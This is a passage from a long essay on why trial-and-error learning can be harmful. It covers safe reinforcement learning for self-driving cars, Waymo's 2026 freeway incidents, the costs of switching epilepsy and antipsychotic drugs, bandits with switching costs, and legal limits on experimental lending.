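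After the imitation stage, they improved the learned part in a simulator. They split the simulated cars into two groups, let one group learn while the other drove with a fixed policy, and swapped the roles over ten rounds. They present the result as a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software and data. The safety rules also depend on predictions of what other cars will do, so the planner may accept a path that leads to a crash if another car brakes when it was predicted to keep going.

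*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check while a vehicle is still learning. Its system, SOAR-Flow, starts with a policy trained on recorded driving and improves it in a simulator and on an uncrewed ground vehicle. Before each action, a filter uses a model of the vehicle to predict its path. If the path breaks a safety condition, the filter looks for a safe alternative, and the policy is trained on the correction. In their tests, the vehicle drove better after this training and needed fewer corrections.

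Their safety theorem makes clear how much the filter depends on its model. Each condition is a number h that must not fall below zero, such as the clearance to an obstacle beyond a required margin. The filter allows h to shrink by no more than a fixed proportion per step, so that the next value is at least ρ × h. If the real vehicle departs from the model by up to e per step, h can eventually fall to as low as

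−e / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 and errors of up to 5 centimetres, the vehicle could come half a metre closer to the obstacle than the margin allows. The theorem also assumes that the filter can always find a safe alternative, but it may not find one if a child runs out from behind a parked van.

### Deliberate mistakes in simulators

In a simulator, a learner can crash without hurting anyone, and designers can arrange crashes to fill the gaps in recordings of good driving. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Most of the crashes came from 13 partly trained versions of a driving program, which made beginners' mistakes such as braking late and running red lights. The researchers also added random noise to the controls and scripted some mistakes into a good driver's behaviour. For example, one script kept the throttle down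 when the driver tried to brake, but only if the car could still stop in time afterwards.

The first dataset covers about 610 hours of simulated driving and contains 30,566 collisions, one every 72 seconds on average. An expert program labelled every moment with the action it would have taken, so the system could learn both what a mistake leads to and what the driver should have done.

Qu and colleagues trained a model on these data to predict the next 1.6 seconds of driving. Every tenth of a second, a planner uses the model to compare 270 possible sequences of actions and favours those with a high predicted reward. They tested several versions three times on each of 76 routes. The planner without a penalty for predicted collisions hit 20.6 pedestrians per 100 km. Adding the penalty reduced this to 12.7, and a further million steps of practice in the simulator reduced it to 8.8. They then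 retrained the system with extra data, including scripted pedestrians who stepped into the car's path, and the rate fell to 5.5. The last version was also more cautious and got stuck in 11% of its runs, up from 6.6%.

The staged crashes may matter more than this particular planner. DreamerV3, an existing learning method that Qu and colleagues trained on the same driving data without the expert's labels, hit only 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km and had a similar overall driving score. Neither system is close to safe enough for public roads. The final SAFER system still hit a pedestrian, another vehicle or a fixed object about every 4.5 km. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison averaged nearly 400,000 km per crash, though the simulated traffic is dense and not directly comparable with ordinary roads.

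A second study, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), measured how many crashes a learner causes when it tries to limit its own exploration. Li, Kooij and Spaan tested their method, COX-Q, in the SMARTS simulator. The learner practised overtaking on a two-lane highway, turning left at an intersection and using a T-junction, the last two without traffic lights. COX-Q explores actions that might earn more reward, but if such an action also looks more dangerous, it changes the direction of exploration so that the estimated danger does not rise. They compared it with methods including CAL, which estimates danger cautiously, and TQC-ORAC, which explores without a limit on the danger during training.

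Each method was trained for 512,000 steps per scenario and then tested in 2,000 runs. The table gives totals across the three scenarios. An unsafe event is a collision or leaving the road, and a timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 6,000 test runs | Timeouts in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
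| TQC-ORAC | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q caused fewer than half as many unsafe events in training as TQC-ORAC, but it still caused about one every 330 steps. Its limit relies on the learner's own estimates of danger, which Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge are unreliable early in training, when the learner has little data.

Compared with CAL, COX-Q had 624 more unsafe events in training and 115 fewer in the tests. At those rates, COX-Q's policy would make up for its extra training crashes after about 33,000 trips. That tradeoff is excellent in a simulator, but on a road, people would be harmed in the 624 extra crashes to make later passengers safer. The comparison is also uncertain, because each method had only one training run per scenario and another run might have produced a different ranking.

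### What simulators miss

These studies suggest an obvious objection to the argument. If a learner can crash thousands of times in a simulator without hurting anyone, it can do all its exploring there and drive on the road with a finished policy. Simulation also eases the problem of rare events, since designers can stage an accident every minute instead of waiting for a billion attempts.

The objection is right about the harm done in training. Kendall and colleagues also used a simulator to find good settings for their learning method, and those settings worked on the real car, but the car still learned its policy on the road. A policy learned entirely in simulation is limited by the simulator's accuracy. *From Learning to Mastery* lists differences in lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and sensor noise as reasons such policies perform worse on real vehicles.

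Other road users are harder to simulate than the car. In SMARTS, cars change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some collisions very hard to avoid. Li, Kooij and Spaan blame this for the poor results in overtaking, where COX-Q had 99 of its 132 test collisions. A learner trained there might become needlessly cautious around cars in the next lane. Qu and colleagues also tested SAFER in a second simulator, MetaDrive, which replays recorded traffic. The recorded cars do not react to the learner, so if the learner slows down, a car behind may hit it. Training can then teach the learner to avoid braking, even though a real driver behind would have braked too.

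SAFER also had an easier view of the road than any real car. It received an accurate overhead map with vehicles and pedestrians already marked, so the tests could not show what happens when a camera fails to detect someone.

The extra million steps in the CARLA simulator improved SAFER's driving score in the four towns where it practised, but had no effect in two towns for which it had no training data. If the benefit disappears in another simulated town, moving to a real city could be worse.

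SAFER's remaining crashes were mostly ones it failed to predict. An earlier version of its risk estimate rated at least 95% of recorded collisions from the training data as more likely than not once they were a second away. In its own tests, the final system had 68 collisions while moving, and it rated only about 5% of them as more likely than not at any point in the last 1.6 seconds. This is to be expected of a planner that avoids the dangers it can predict. The designers can stage more of these unpredicted crashes only after they have found out what they are.

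### Waymo's driverless taxis in 2026

By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. At the exploring car's rate of 1,200 crashes per million miles, they would have crashed about 325,000 times, far more than they actually did.

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the difference as 841 injury crashes. Together, the 82% and 841 figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

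The IIHS comparison supports the same conclusion. TechSpot reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, 68% below the human figure. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles belong to versions that no longer exist. This is a serious problem for measuring very rare accidents. If one in a billion merging manoeuvres ended in an accident, Waymo would have to drive almost as many miles as its whole record before a single one could be expected, and its software would change many times along the way.

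A car that does not explore at random can still handle some situations badly. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. It paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026, after its cars had entered construction zones. It made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

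On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused its freeway rides in all other cities. It says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

The incidents could have happened without any random action. A construction closure changes the normal layout of a road, and a driving program can misjudge the situation and choose a wrong action that looks best to it. The regulator's main complaint was that cars kept entering construction zones after the changes Waymo made in the spring. Avoiding exploration therefore prevents one cause of crashes, but Waymo still has to learn about situations its cars do not yet handle. It is still testing on freeways, with specialists behind the wheel.

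## Switching costs in medical treatment

An acceptable medical treatment can still be harmful to try because the patient has to give up another treatment first. Suppose two epilepsy drugs work equally well on average. A newly diagnosed patient can start on either, but a patient who has gone a year without a seizure on one drug may have a seizure if her doctor moves her to the other. A learner that switches patients between the drugs to compare them can therefore do harm even though neither drug is unsafe.

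A switching cost is a loss caused by the change itself, regardless of which option is better. In medicine, changing a patient's treatment may cause a relapse or withdrawal symptoms. The term also applies when a hospital changes its policy, the rule its doctors follow when choosing treatments, because the hospital has to get expert approval and retrain its staff.

A patient's treatment and the policy that determines it can change independently. Under a policy of raising the dose whenever blood pressure falls, a patient's treatment may change ten times in a night while the policy stays the same for years. A hospital that adopts a new first-choice drug for new patients changes its policy without changing anyone's current treatment.

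In Thompson's original bandit problem, every round brings a new patient who receives a single drug, so nobody switches drugs. Switching burdens patients when the rounds are days or months in one person's treatment. An epsilon-greedy learner that chose daily between two drugs, with ε = 0.1, would take the patient off the better drug about 17 times a year, usually for a single day.

### Changing epilepsy drugs

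*Seizure recurrence and remission after switching antiepileptic drugs* (Wang, Mintzer and colleagues, 2013) followed 43 patients who moved from an older drug, phenytoin or carbamazepine, to a newer one. Many were free of seizures and switched because of side effects or worries about long-term harm. The researchers matched each patient who switched with two patients of the same seizure status who stayed on their drug. Over the next six months, seizures returned in 5 of the 23 seizure-free patients who switched (21.7%) and in 2 of the 46 who stayed (4.3%).

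The numbers are small, and the two groups differed in how many drugs had already failed. After adjusting for this, Wang and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recurrence were 6.53 times higher with a switch, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 61.19. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a negligible increase to a very large one.

Several of the same researchers repeated the comparison with closer matching in *Seizure outcome after switching antiepileptic drugs* (Finamore, Sperling and colleagues, 2016). They included changes between any two drugs and matched patients by their original drug and, as closely as possible, by the number of earlier failures. Seizures returned in 2 of 12 seizure-free patients who switched (16.7%) and in 1 of 36 who stayed on their original drug (2.8%). The added risk was about 14 percentage points over six months, close to the earlier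 result. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and if one of the two patients who relapsed after switching had remained seizure-free, the estimate would have fallen below 6 points.

Both studies also covered patients whose seizures had not stopped, and switching brought them no clear benefit. In the second study, 10 of the 27 who switched went the next six months without a seizure, compared with 15 of the 27 who stayed on their current drug. Finamore and colleagues conclude that many apparent successes of a new drug are spontaneous remissions. A doctor who saw only the 10 patients who improved after switching would probably have credited the new drug.

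Neither study can prove that switching caused the extra seizures, because doctors and patients decided who would switch. Matching removes only the differences that researchers have recorded. For example, the seizure records for both groups in the second study left out isolated auras, which are brief sensations that can themselves be small seizures. If doctors tended to switch patients who reported auras, and those patients were already more likely to relapse, switching would look more dangerous than it was.

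Random assignment would settle the question, but Finamore and colleagues expect recruiting enough patients to be daunting. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 70 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 14-percentage-point difference in recurrence, and more than 300 per group if the true difference were 5 points. If switching did raise the risk by 14 points, the trial would also cause about ten recurrences among the 70 patients assigned to switch.

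### Staying on an antipsychotic

CATIE, a large American trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, randomly assigned patients to one of five drugs, and some were assigned the drug they were already taking. *Effectiveness of Switching Antipsychotic Medications* (Essock et al., 2006) used this random assignment to compare patients who stayed on their drug with patients who switched. The main measure was how long patients took the assigned drug before stopping for any reason.

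Among patients assigned to olanzapine, 77 were already taking it and 237 were not. For risperidone, the numbers were 62 and 259. About half of those who stayed on their drug later stopped it, compared with more than 70% of those who had switched to it. At any given time, patients who had stayed were stopping at 69% of the rate of those who had switched (hazard ratio 0.69, p = 0.007). The two groups did not differ significantly in how their symptoms changed, so these results don't show that switching made patients' illness worse.

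This comparison still mixes two kinds of patient, since earlier doctors had chosen who was taking olanzapine when the trial began. Essock and colleagues therefore also took the patients who arrived on each drug and compared those randomly assigned to stay on it with those randomly assigned to switch. The 319 patients who arrived on olanzapine did much better if they stayed on it. For the 271 who arrived on risperidone, staying or switching made no difference. The 94 who arrived on quetiapine seemed to do worse if they stayed on it than if they switched to olanzapine or risperidone.

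A switching cost combined with a difference between the drugs would produce much the same pattern as these seemingly inconsistent results. In the analysis of olanzapine and risperidone, patients stopped olanzapine at 76% of the rate at which they stopped risperidone. A patient who moves from olanzapine to risperidone therefore incurs the switching cost and also gets a worse drug. In the fitted model, patients who stay on olanzapine stop treatment at 0.69 × 0.76, or about 52%, of the rate of those who move to risperidone. A patient who moves the other way incurs the switching cost but gets a better drug, so the two effects nearly cancel. In the model, patients who stay on risperidone stop treatment at 0.69 / 0.76, or about 91%, of the rate of those who move to olanzapine.

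The editorial published with the study, *Switch or Stay?*, welcomed it as evidence of a "therapeutic cost of changing medication" and overstated the result by saying that patients who switched always fared worse. It also gives a good reason to doubt that the change itself was harmful. The patients had taken antipsychotics for more than 14 years on average and had probably tried several, so many of them had ended up on a drug that suited them better than a random choice would. Those who stayed would then have done better because of the drug, not because they avoided a change. Moving patients back to their old drug could help distinguish the two explanations. If the old drug simply suits them better, they should recover, whereas if changing drugs is itself harmful, the second change should harm them too.

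Essock and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they planned it after the trial. They also note that patients fully satisfied with their drug were unlikely to have volunteered, and that the doses used may have favoured olanzapine. They do not advise every patient to stay on their current drug, and earlier randomised evidence favours switching to clozapine for people whose schizophrenia has not responded to conventional drugs.

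Much of the risk in switching drugs is losing the old drug's protection. In *Antipsychotic dose reduction and discontinuation versus maintenance treatment*, Moncrieff, Crellin and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned patients to continue their antipsychotic or gradually reduce it. According to *RADAR Trial*, a commentary on the results, 25% of the reduction group had a severe relapse within two years, compared with 13% of those who continued. These figures indicate what could happen if a new drug failed, but they don't measure the risk of switching itself, because a switch replaces the old drug's protection with the new drug's.

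### Changing the product and keeping the drug

Robinson, Hankins and colleagues (2013), in *Maintaining stable symptom control in inflammatory bowel disease*, tested whether patients are harmed by switching between versions of the same medicine. They studied mesalazine, a drug that people with inflammatory bowel disease take to prevent flare-ups. Several companies sell it in tablets that release it at different points in the gut. The researchers used British pharmacy records to follow 568 patients who began on one brand, Asacol. Over 18 months, 24.4% of those who switched product relapsed, compared with 23.1% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

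The researchers then looked only at the 276 patients who collected at least 80% of their prescribed medicine. In this group, 62 of the 236 who switched relapsed (26.3%), compared with 3 of the 40 who did not switch (7.5%). The researchers suggest that poor adherence had hidden the harm in the full group, because switching has little effect on patients who often skip their tablets.

That explanation predicts no difference among the less adherent patients, but subtraction gives a large one in the opposite direction. Roughly 23% of those who switched relapsed, compared with well over 40% of the 27 who stayed. It is hard to see how a new brand could protect people who take their medicine irregularly. Both results more likely reflect chance, or differences between the patients who switched and those who did not.

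The pharmacy records also contained no diagnoses, so the researchers counted a doubling of the medicine supplied as a relapse, a measure that nobody had validated. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer a causal link but still advise caution about switching stable patients. One of the researchers worked for Warner Chilcott, which sold Asacol.

Better evidence comes from biosimilars, which are close copies of medicines made in living cells. NOR-SWITCH, a Norwegian trial reported in *Switching from originator infliximab to biosimilar CT-P13 compared with maintained treatment* (2017), enrolled 482 patients who were stable on infliximab, an antibody used against arthritis, bowel disease and psoriasis. The trial randomly assigned half to stay on the original product and half to switch to a cheaper copy. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who had switched. After a year,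 the disease had worsened in 26% of those who stayed and 30% of those who switched.

The investigators had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 15 points would be acceptable. The confidence interval included differences of up to 12.7 points in favour of staying on the original, so the trial met that standard but could not rule out a harm nearly as large as the one suspected in epilepsy. Later results make such a harm less likely. *Long‐term efficacy and safety of biosimilar infliximab (CT‐P13)* reports that when the patients who had stayed on the original switched to the copy too, 11.6% got worse over the next six months, compared with 16.8% of those who had switched a year earlier. *Impact of switching between reference biologics and biosimilars*, a review of 17 trials with 6,562 rheumatoid arthritis patients, found that switching did not affect how well the treatment worked.

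Switching to another manufacturer's version of the same drug therefore seems to do little or no harm when patients don't know which version they are taking. When a switch does cause harm, it is probably because the body has adapted to one substance and is then given a different one. The amount of harm depends on the disease and the two drugs.

### Effects that carry over

Switching treatments also makes it harder to learn from the results. Doctors usually raise the dose of a new epilepsy drug step by step while they lower the old one, and for some weeks the patient may not have enough of either. One of Finamore and colleagues' patients had a seizure while taking low doses of both levetiracetam and lamotrigine, then had none for more than six months on a full dose of lamotrigine. A learner that judged lamotrigine by the first few weeks would have wrongly recorded it as ineffective.

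The same problem can bias a trial with hundreds of patients. In CATIE, 28% of the patients assigned to olanzapine were already taking it, while only 2% of those assigned to perphenazine, an older drug, were already taking perphenazine. More of the olanzapine group therefore avoided the strain of switching. When Essock and colleagues excluded everyone assigned to the drug they were already taking, patients still stayed on olanzapine longest, for a median of 7.7 months compared with 5.6 for perphenazine. But olanzapine's lead was smaller, and the overall difference between the drugs was no longer statistically significant, partly because the analysis included fewer patients.

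Waiting for the old drug's effects to fade before recording results would reduce this bias, but it would also lengthen every trial of an action. A learner that needs many comparisons would spend much of its time waiting.

### How much switching costs add to regret

The simplest mathematical model ignores carry-over and charges the learner a fixed price for each change. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, study a bandit problem in which every action has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round, and the learner pays 1 more whenever it takes a different action from the round before. Regret is then

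(total loss + number of switches) − (total loss of the best single action)

The losses may follow any pattern over time that is fixed before the start. Researchers want a guarantee that holds for the worst pattern, which is much harder to achieve than in the earlier examples, where success rates were constant. Without a switching cost, the best possible guarantee for a fixed number of actions grows like T^(1/2), where T is the number of rounds. Dekel and colleagues proved that with the cost, it grows almost like T^(2/3).

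A simple method achieves T^(2/3). The learner divides the run into blocks of B rounds and keeps to one action within each block:

1. There are T/B blocks, so the learner pays for at most T/B switches.
2. A standard bandit method, treating each block as one big round, has regret of about (T/B)^(1/2) blocks. Each block can lose up to B, so this comes to (TB)^(1/2).
3. Longer blocks reduce the cost of switching but increase the regret within blocks. The two are equal when B = T^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3).

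In a million rounds, this gives blocks of 100 rounds, up to 10,000 switches and about 10,000 in other losses, ignoring constant factors.

Dekel and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. In their proof, the losses of all the actions drift up and down together, but one action's loss is always lower by a small gap ε. A learner that keeps to one action cannot tell whether that action is the best one, because it never sees the losses of the others. Its only clue is the jump of ε, on top of the ordinary drift, when it switches to or from the best action. A doctor whose patients get better and worse by themselves faces a similar problem.

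For the drift, Dekel and colleagues use a random walk in which each round adds a random step to the value from a particular earlier round. Changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to a 0 gives the earlier round, so round 180 builds on round 176. In a million rounds, no value is the sum of more than 20 steps, which keeps the losses between 0 and 1, and the learner gets no more than about 20 useful comparisons from any switch. An ordinary random walk, in which each round builds on the one just before it, would soon leave that range. If the losses instead varied independently around a fixed average, the learner could take each action for one long stretch and compare the averages, with hardly any switching.

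A rough calculation shows where the power of two thirds comes from. One noisy jump reveals little about a small gap ε, so the learner needs about 1/ε² switches to identify the better action, and those switches add about 1/ε² to its loss. If it doesn't identify the better action, it loses about ε per round, or εT in total. The worst gap for the learner makes these two losses equal, which happens at ε = T^(−1/3), where each is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that gap is 0.01 and the learner loses about 10,000 either way.

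If the learner could see the losses of all the actions in every round, it could detect the gap between them without switching. Regret would then grow only like T^(1/2), even with a penalty for each switch. The extra regret in the bandit problem therefore comes from having to switch to learn.

The calculation leaves out logarithmic factors, and for 13 years nobody knew exactly how large they were. Gan (2026) then proved in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* that the exact rate for a fixed number of actions is (T/log T)^(2/3). The table compares the rates, without constants and using natural logarithms.

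| Setting | Rate | A million rounds | A trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Unit switching cost, best possible | (T/log T)^(2/3) | about 1,700 | about 11 million |
| Unit switching cost, simple blocks | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 100 million |

The constants could change the figures a lot, so a learner's loss over a million rounds may be well above or below 1,700. But the growth is real, and over a trillion rounds the best possible rate is about 11 times the rate without switching costs.

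Gan's method gets more information from each switch than simple blocks do. The learner usually switches between two candidate actions at a random moment within a block. It compares the average loss just before and just after the switch over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, which gives most weight to the rounds nearest the switch. It also briefly tries other actions, more often after a large loss, to cancel an error that the blocks would otherwise introduce.

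This works because the model assumes that the learner observes an action's true loss as soon as it takes the action. With medicines, observations from the first days after a switch are often the least reliable, because the old drug is still wearing off and the dose of the new one is still rising. Doctors therefore cannot count on the same improvement, and this carry-over probably makes learning harder than the model suggests.

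### Changing a hospital's policy

*Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2020) addresses the cost of changing a policy. A learning program in a hospital could not change its policy after every patient, because experts would have to approve each new version. It would have to collect data under an approved policy for a while before proposing a replacement.

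A learner that switches rarely can learn almost as well if the environment is stable. Each action's average result then stays the same over time, so a long run of one action gives a good estimate, and the learner doesn't have to keep switching back to compare it with the alternatives. Auer and colleagues, who devised UCB1, used this in a variant called UCB2. Each time an action has the highest total of average result and uncertainty bonus, the learner commits to it for a run of rounds, and each action's runs grow by a constant factor. If each run is 1.5 times as long as the action's previous one, no action can have more than about 35 runs in a million rounds. With two actions, the learner switches at most about 70 times, and regret still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Some methods for stable bandit problems need even fewer updates. Bai and colleagues describe earlier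 work showing that the number of batches needed to match the best worst-case rate grows like log log T, and log log T is only about 2.6 for a million rounds.

Bai and colleagues extended the idea to tasks in which actions change the situation. Their program keeps two sets of estimates, updating the first after every episode and choosing actions from the second. It refreshes the second set's estimate for a given situation and action only when the number of trials of that pair reaches the next point on a schedule, and these points get further apart over time. The number of policy changes grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes, and the regret guarantee is of the same order as for the version that updates constantly.

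One way to measure switching cost is to count every situation in which the new policy differs from the old. A revision that affects 1,000 types of patient then counts as 1,000 changes, although a hospital committee might approve it at one meeting. *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2021) argues that in medicine it makes more sense to count the revision once. Its method describes situations by d numerical features and replaces the policy only when the learner has about doubled its information in some direction of the feature space. The number of replacements is of order dH log K, where H is the number of decisions per episode and K is the number of episodes, and does not depend on how many types of patient there are.

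*A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) compared rules for when to replace a policy in a simulation of sepsis treatment, 56 Atari games and six robot-control tasks. Replacing the policy every 1,000 steps, whatever the program had learned, worked much better than the rules based on theory. The best rule overall compared how the old and new neural networks represented the same situations and replaced the policy when those representations differed enough.

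Changing the policy less often does not make exploration safer for patients, because an approved policy can still give untried doses and move a patient from drug to drug. Committing to one drug for a long run can also delay the response to bad results. With the runs described above, if UCB2 selects the worse drug again after 600 patients have received it, about 300 more receive it before the next choice.

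### How far switching costs support the argument

Switching costs usually support a weaker conclusion than the risk of catastrophe, which no later success can repair. They are a reason to explore rarely and to stop when too little time remains to benefit. Suppose each change of drug causes a one-time loss of 10 points of well-being, and a new drug has a 50% chance of being better by 1 point a month. If it is no better, the patient changes back. The expected loss is 10 points from the first change and 5 from the possible return, so the trial is worthwhile if the patient can expect to use the new drug for more than 30 months, but not if only a year of treatment remains.

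A learner can also adapt to a higher switching cost. If the cost in the block method rises from 1 to 1,000, the best block length over a million rounds grows from 100 rounds to 10,000. The learner then makes at most 100 switches instead of 10,000, and its regret rises only about tenfold. Raising the penalty for a crash has no such effect, because Lai and Robbins's minimum number of trials stays the same. This difference arises because the learner is given the switching cost in advance and can limit its switches, but has to find out by trial which actions lead to crashes.

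Some switches risk a catastrophe. A seizure can kill a patient who is driving, and a psychotic relapse can endanger the patient and others. *Benefits and risks of antipsychotic discontinuation*, a 2025 article, adds that antipsychotics may work less well when restarted after a relapse, so going back to the old drug might not restore the patient's stability. The original argument applies in full to such cases, but the unsafe action is switching a patient who is stable on drug A to drug B, even though drug B may be quite safe for someone else. A Markov decision process can represent this by including the current treatment in the patient's state.

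Switching costs fall on patients who already have a treatment that works. A newly diagnosed patient has no such treatment to lose, so a hospital can compare two accepted drugs without switching anyone, by giving different drugs to different new patients. The case is less clear for a patient who is doing badly, since switching puts little stability at risk but, based on the epilepsy evidence, may not help much either.

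## Legal limits in finance

The law may forbid a bank or trading firm from trying an action that would earn money and endanger nobody. A large penalty in the reward does not represent this prohibition, because a learner would still take the action whenever the expected profit exceeded the penalty. A legal constraint removes the action from the learner's choices, whatever it would earn.

Financial law limits exploration in three ways. It bans some actions, such as placing orders to mislead other traders. It lets a bank approve or refuse a loan, but makes a decision by lottery hard to justify. And it allows certain loans only after the bank has checked that the borrower can repay, so the bank cannot grant one purely as an experiment.

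### Loans that nobody granted

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so a bank that refuses everyone who rents a home will never discover whether tenants repay. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) treats this "bank loan problem" as a bandit problem with two actions. Approving earns 1 if the applicant repays and loses 1 if not, while refusing always earns 0. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) concludes that lenders must choose between improving their risk estimates and acting on the ones they have.

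Lenders can reduce sampling bias by approving some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how Monedo, an online lender, randomly approved 1,967 applicants for small loans in Spain, including people it would normally have refused. Among these randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind with their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

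The experiment gives a rough estimate of how many good borrowers Monedo's usual policy turned away. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random borrowers were typical of everyone who applied, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have fallen behind, and the other 16% to 27% would have repaid.

It also left about 530 more borrowers in serious arrears than if the same number of loans had gone to normally accepted applicants. For their profit estimates, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender loses half of what each defaulting borrower owes, the extra defaults cost it about $117,000. A lender can survive that loss, but each of the 530 borrowers is struggling to pay a debt and probably has a damaged credit record.

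Approving applicants at random across all risk levels is a poorly targeted experiment, because a bank has little use for precise figures on people who will almost certainly default. Kiefer and Larson (2004), in *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring*, recommend lending just beyond the current cut-off instead. In their simulation, applicants have risk grades from 1 to 20, and the bank makes 1,000 loans at each grade up to 11. Extrapolating from those loans, it predicts that 5.2% of loans at grade 12 would default. The true rate is 4.1%, so the bank may be rejecting profitable loans. If it spreads the same 11,000 loans over grades 1 to 12, its model predicts about 4.6%, and counting the defaults at grade 12 gives about 4.1%. By their formula, the experiment causes about 30 extra defaults. The bank can then move the cut-off slightly and repeat the experiment.

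The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter that the US deposit insurer wrote in 2007 for its bank examiners, calls lending to applicants a bank would normally refuse, just to improve a model, "cost-prohibitive and potentially detrimental". Lenders therefore usually guess how refused applicants would have behaved, although Kiefer and Larson point out that guesses derived from existing records add no information to them. The FDIC's remark is not a ban, and according to BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, some large creditors have approved every applicant for a short period, with low credit limits for those they would normally have refused. These limits cap the bank's loss on each trial, but there is no way to cap the harm from a collision at full speed.

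### Giving a reason for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. A lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), this duty dates from amendments of 1976 and is meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their next application.

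The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit to describe accurately the factors it considered. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Suppose a bank runs an epsilon-greedy program, and a random draw leads it to refuse a woman with an excellent record. A notice citing her income would be false, because the real reason was the draw, but mentioning the draw would give her nothing to correct. The commentary does not mention lotteries, so this is a matter of interpretation, but a bank would have trouble defending such a refusal.

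Randomly approving some applicants who score below the cut-off is easier to defend than randomly refusing applicants. Those who score below the cut-off and lose the draw would also have been refused under the ordinary policy, so the low score is still a true reason for the refusal, though a strict reader might say that losing the draw was also a reason. The bank has no use for random refusals anyway, because it would lose money and learn nothing from them.

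Lotteries also have a practical weakness. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that if a bank tosses a coin for borderline applicants, an applicant could keep asking for another toss until the answer was yes. Even if each draw had only a one in ten chance of approval, someone who applied 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting the loan. To prevent this, the bank would have to make one draw per person and keep to the result.

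A draw with equal chances for everyone does not favour any group, but a program that explores where its estimates are least certain might, because it has the least data on groups that rarely borrowed before. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which an unjustified unequal effect could make a lending practice illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a rule published in April 2026 removed this test from July 21. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and put new conditions on special-purpose credit programs.

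The change may not last. Fair-housing groups and two analytics companies are challenging the rule in court, although Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask for a preliminary order to suspend it. The parties can file written arguments until January 12, 2027, and an appeal is likely. An exploration policy that complies with Regulation B in December 2026 might violate it again after a judgment.

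The changes left the duty to give reasons in place. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on applying that duty to complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the commentary still requires accurate reasons, whatever kind of program makes the decision.

### Loans that require a check

For some loans, US law also requires the lender to look at the borrower's finances before lending. Under Regulation Z, a mortgage lender must determine, reasonably and in good faith, that the borrower will be able to repay. A credit card company must consider whether the customer can afford the minimum payments. Neither rule covers most personal loans.

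EU law now goes further. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, allows a lender to grant consumer credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. If the assessment is automated, the borrower can ask for an explanation and a human review. A bank could still follow Kiefer and Larson's advice under such a rule, since 96% of the borrowers just beyond the cut-off in their example repay. Repeating Monedo's experiment, in which two thirds of the borrowers fell behind, would be much harder.

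Other EU rules make an unexplained lottery even harder. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people subject to an automated credit assessment can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The AI Act of 2024 classes systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on documentation, risk management and human oversight. The Act set their start for August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it to December 2027 at the latest.

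### A trading program that discovered spoofing

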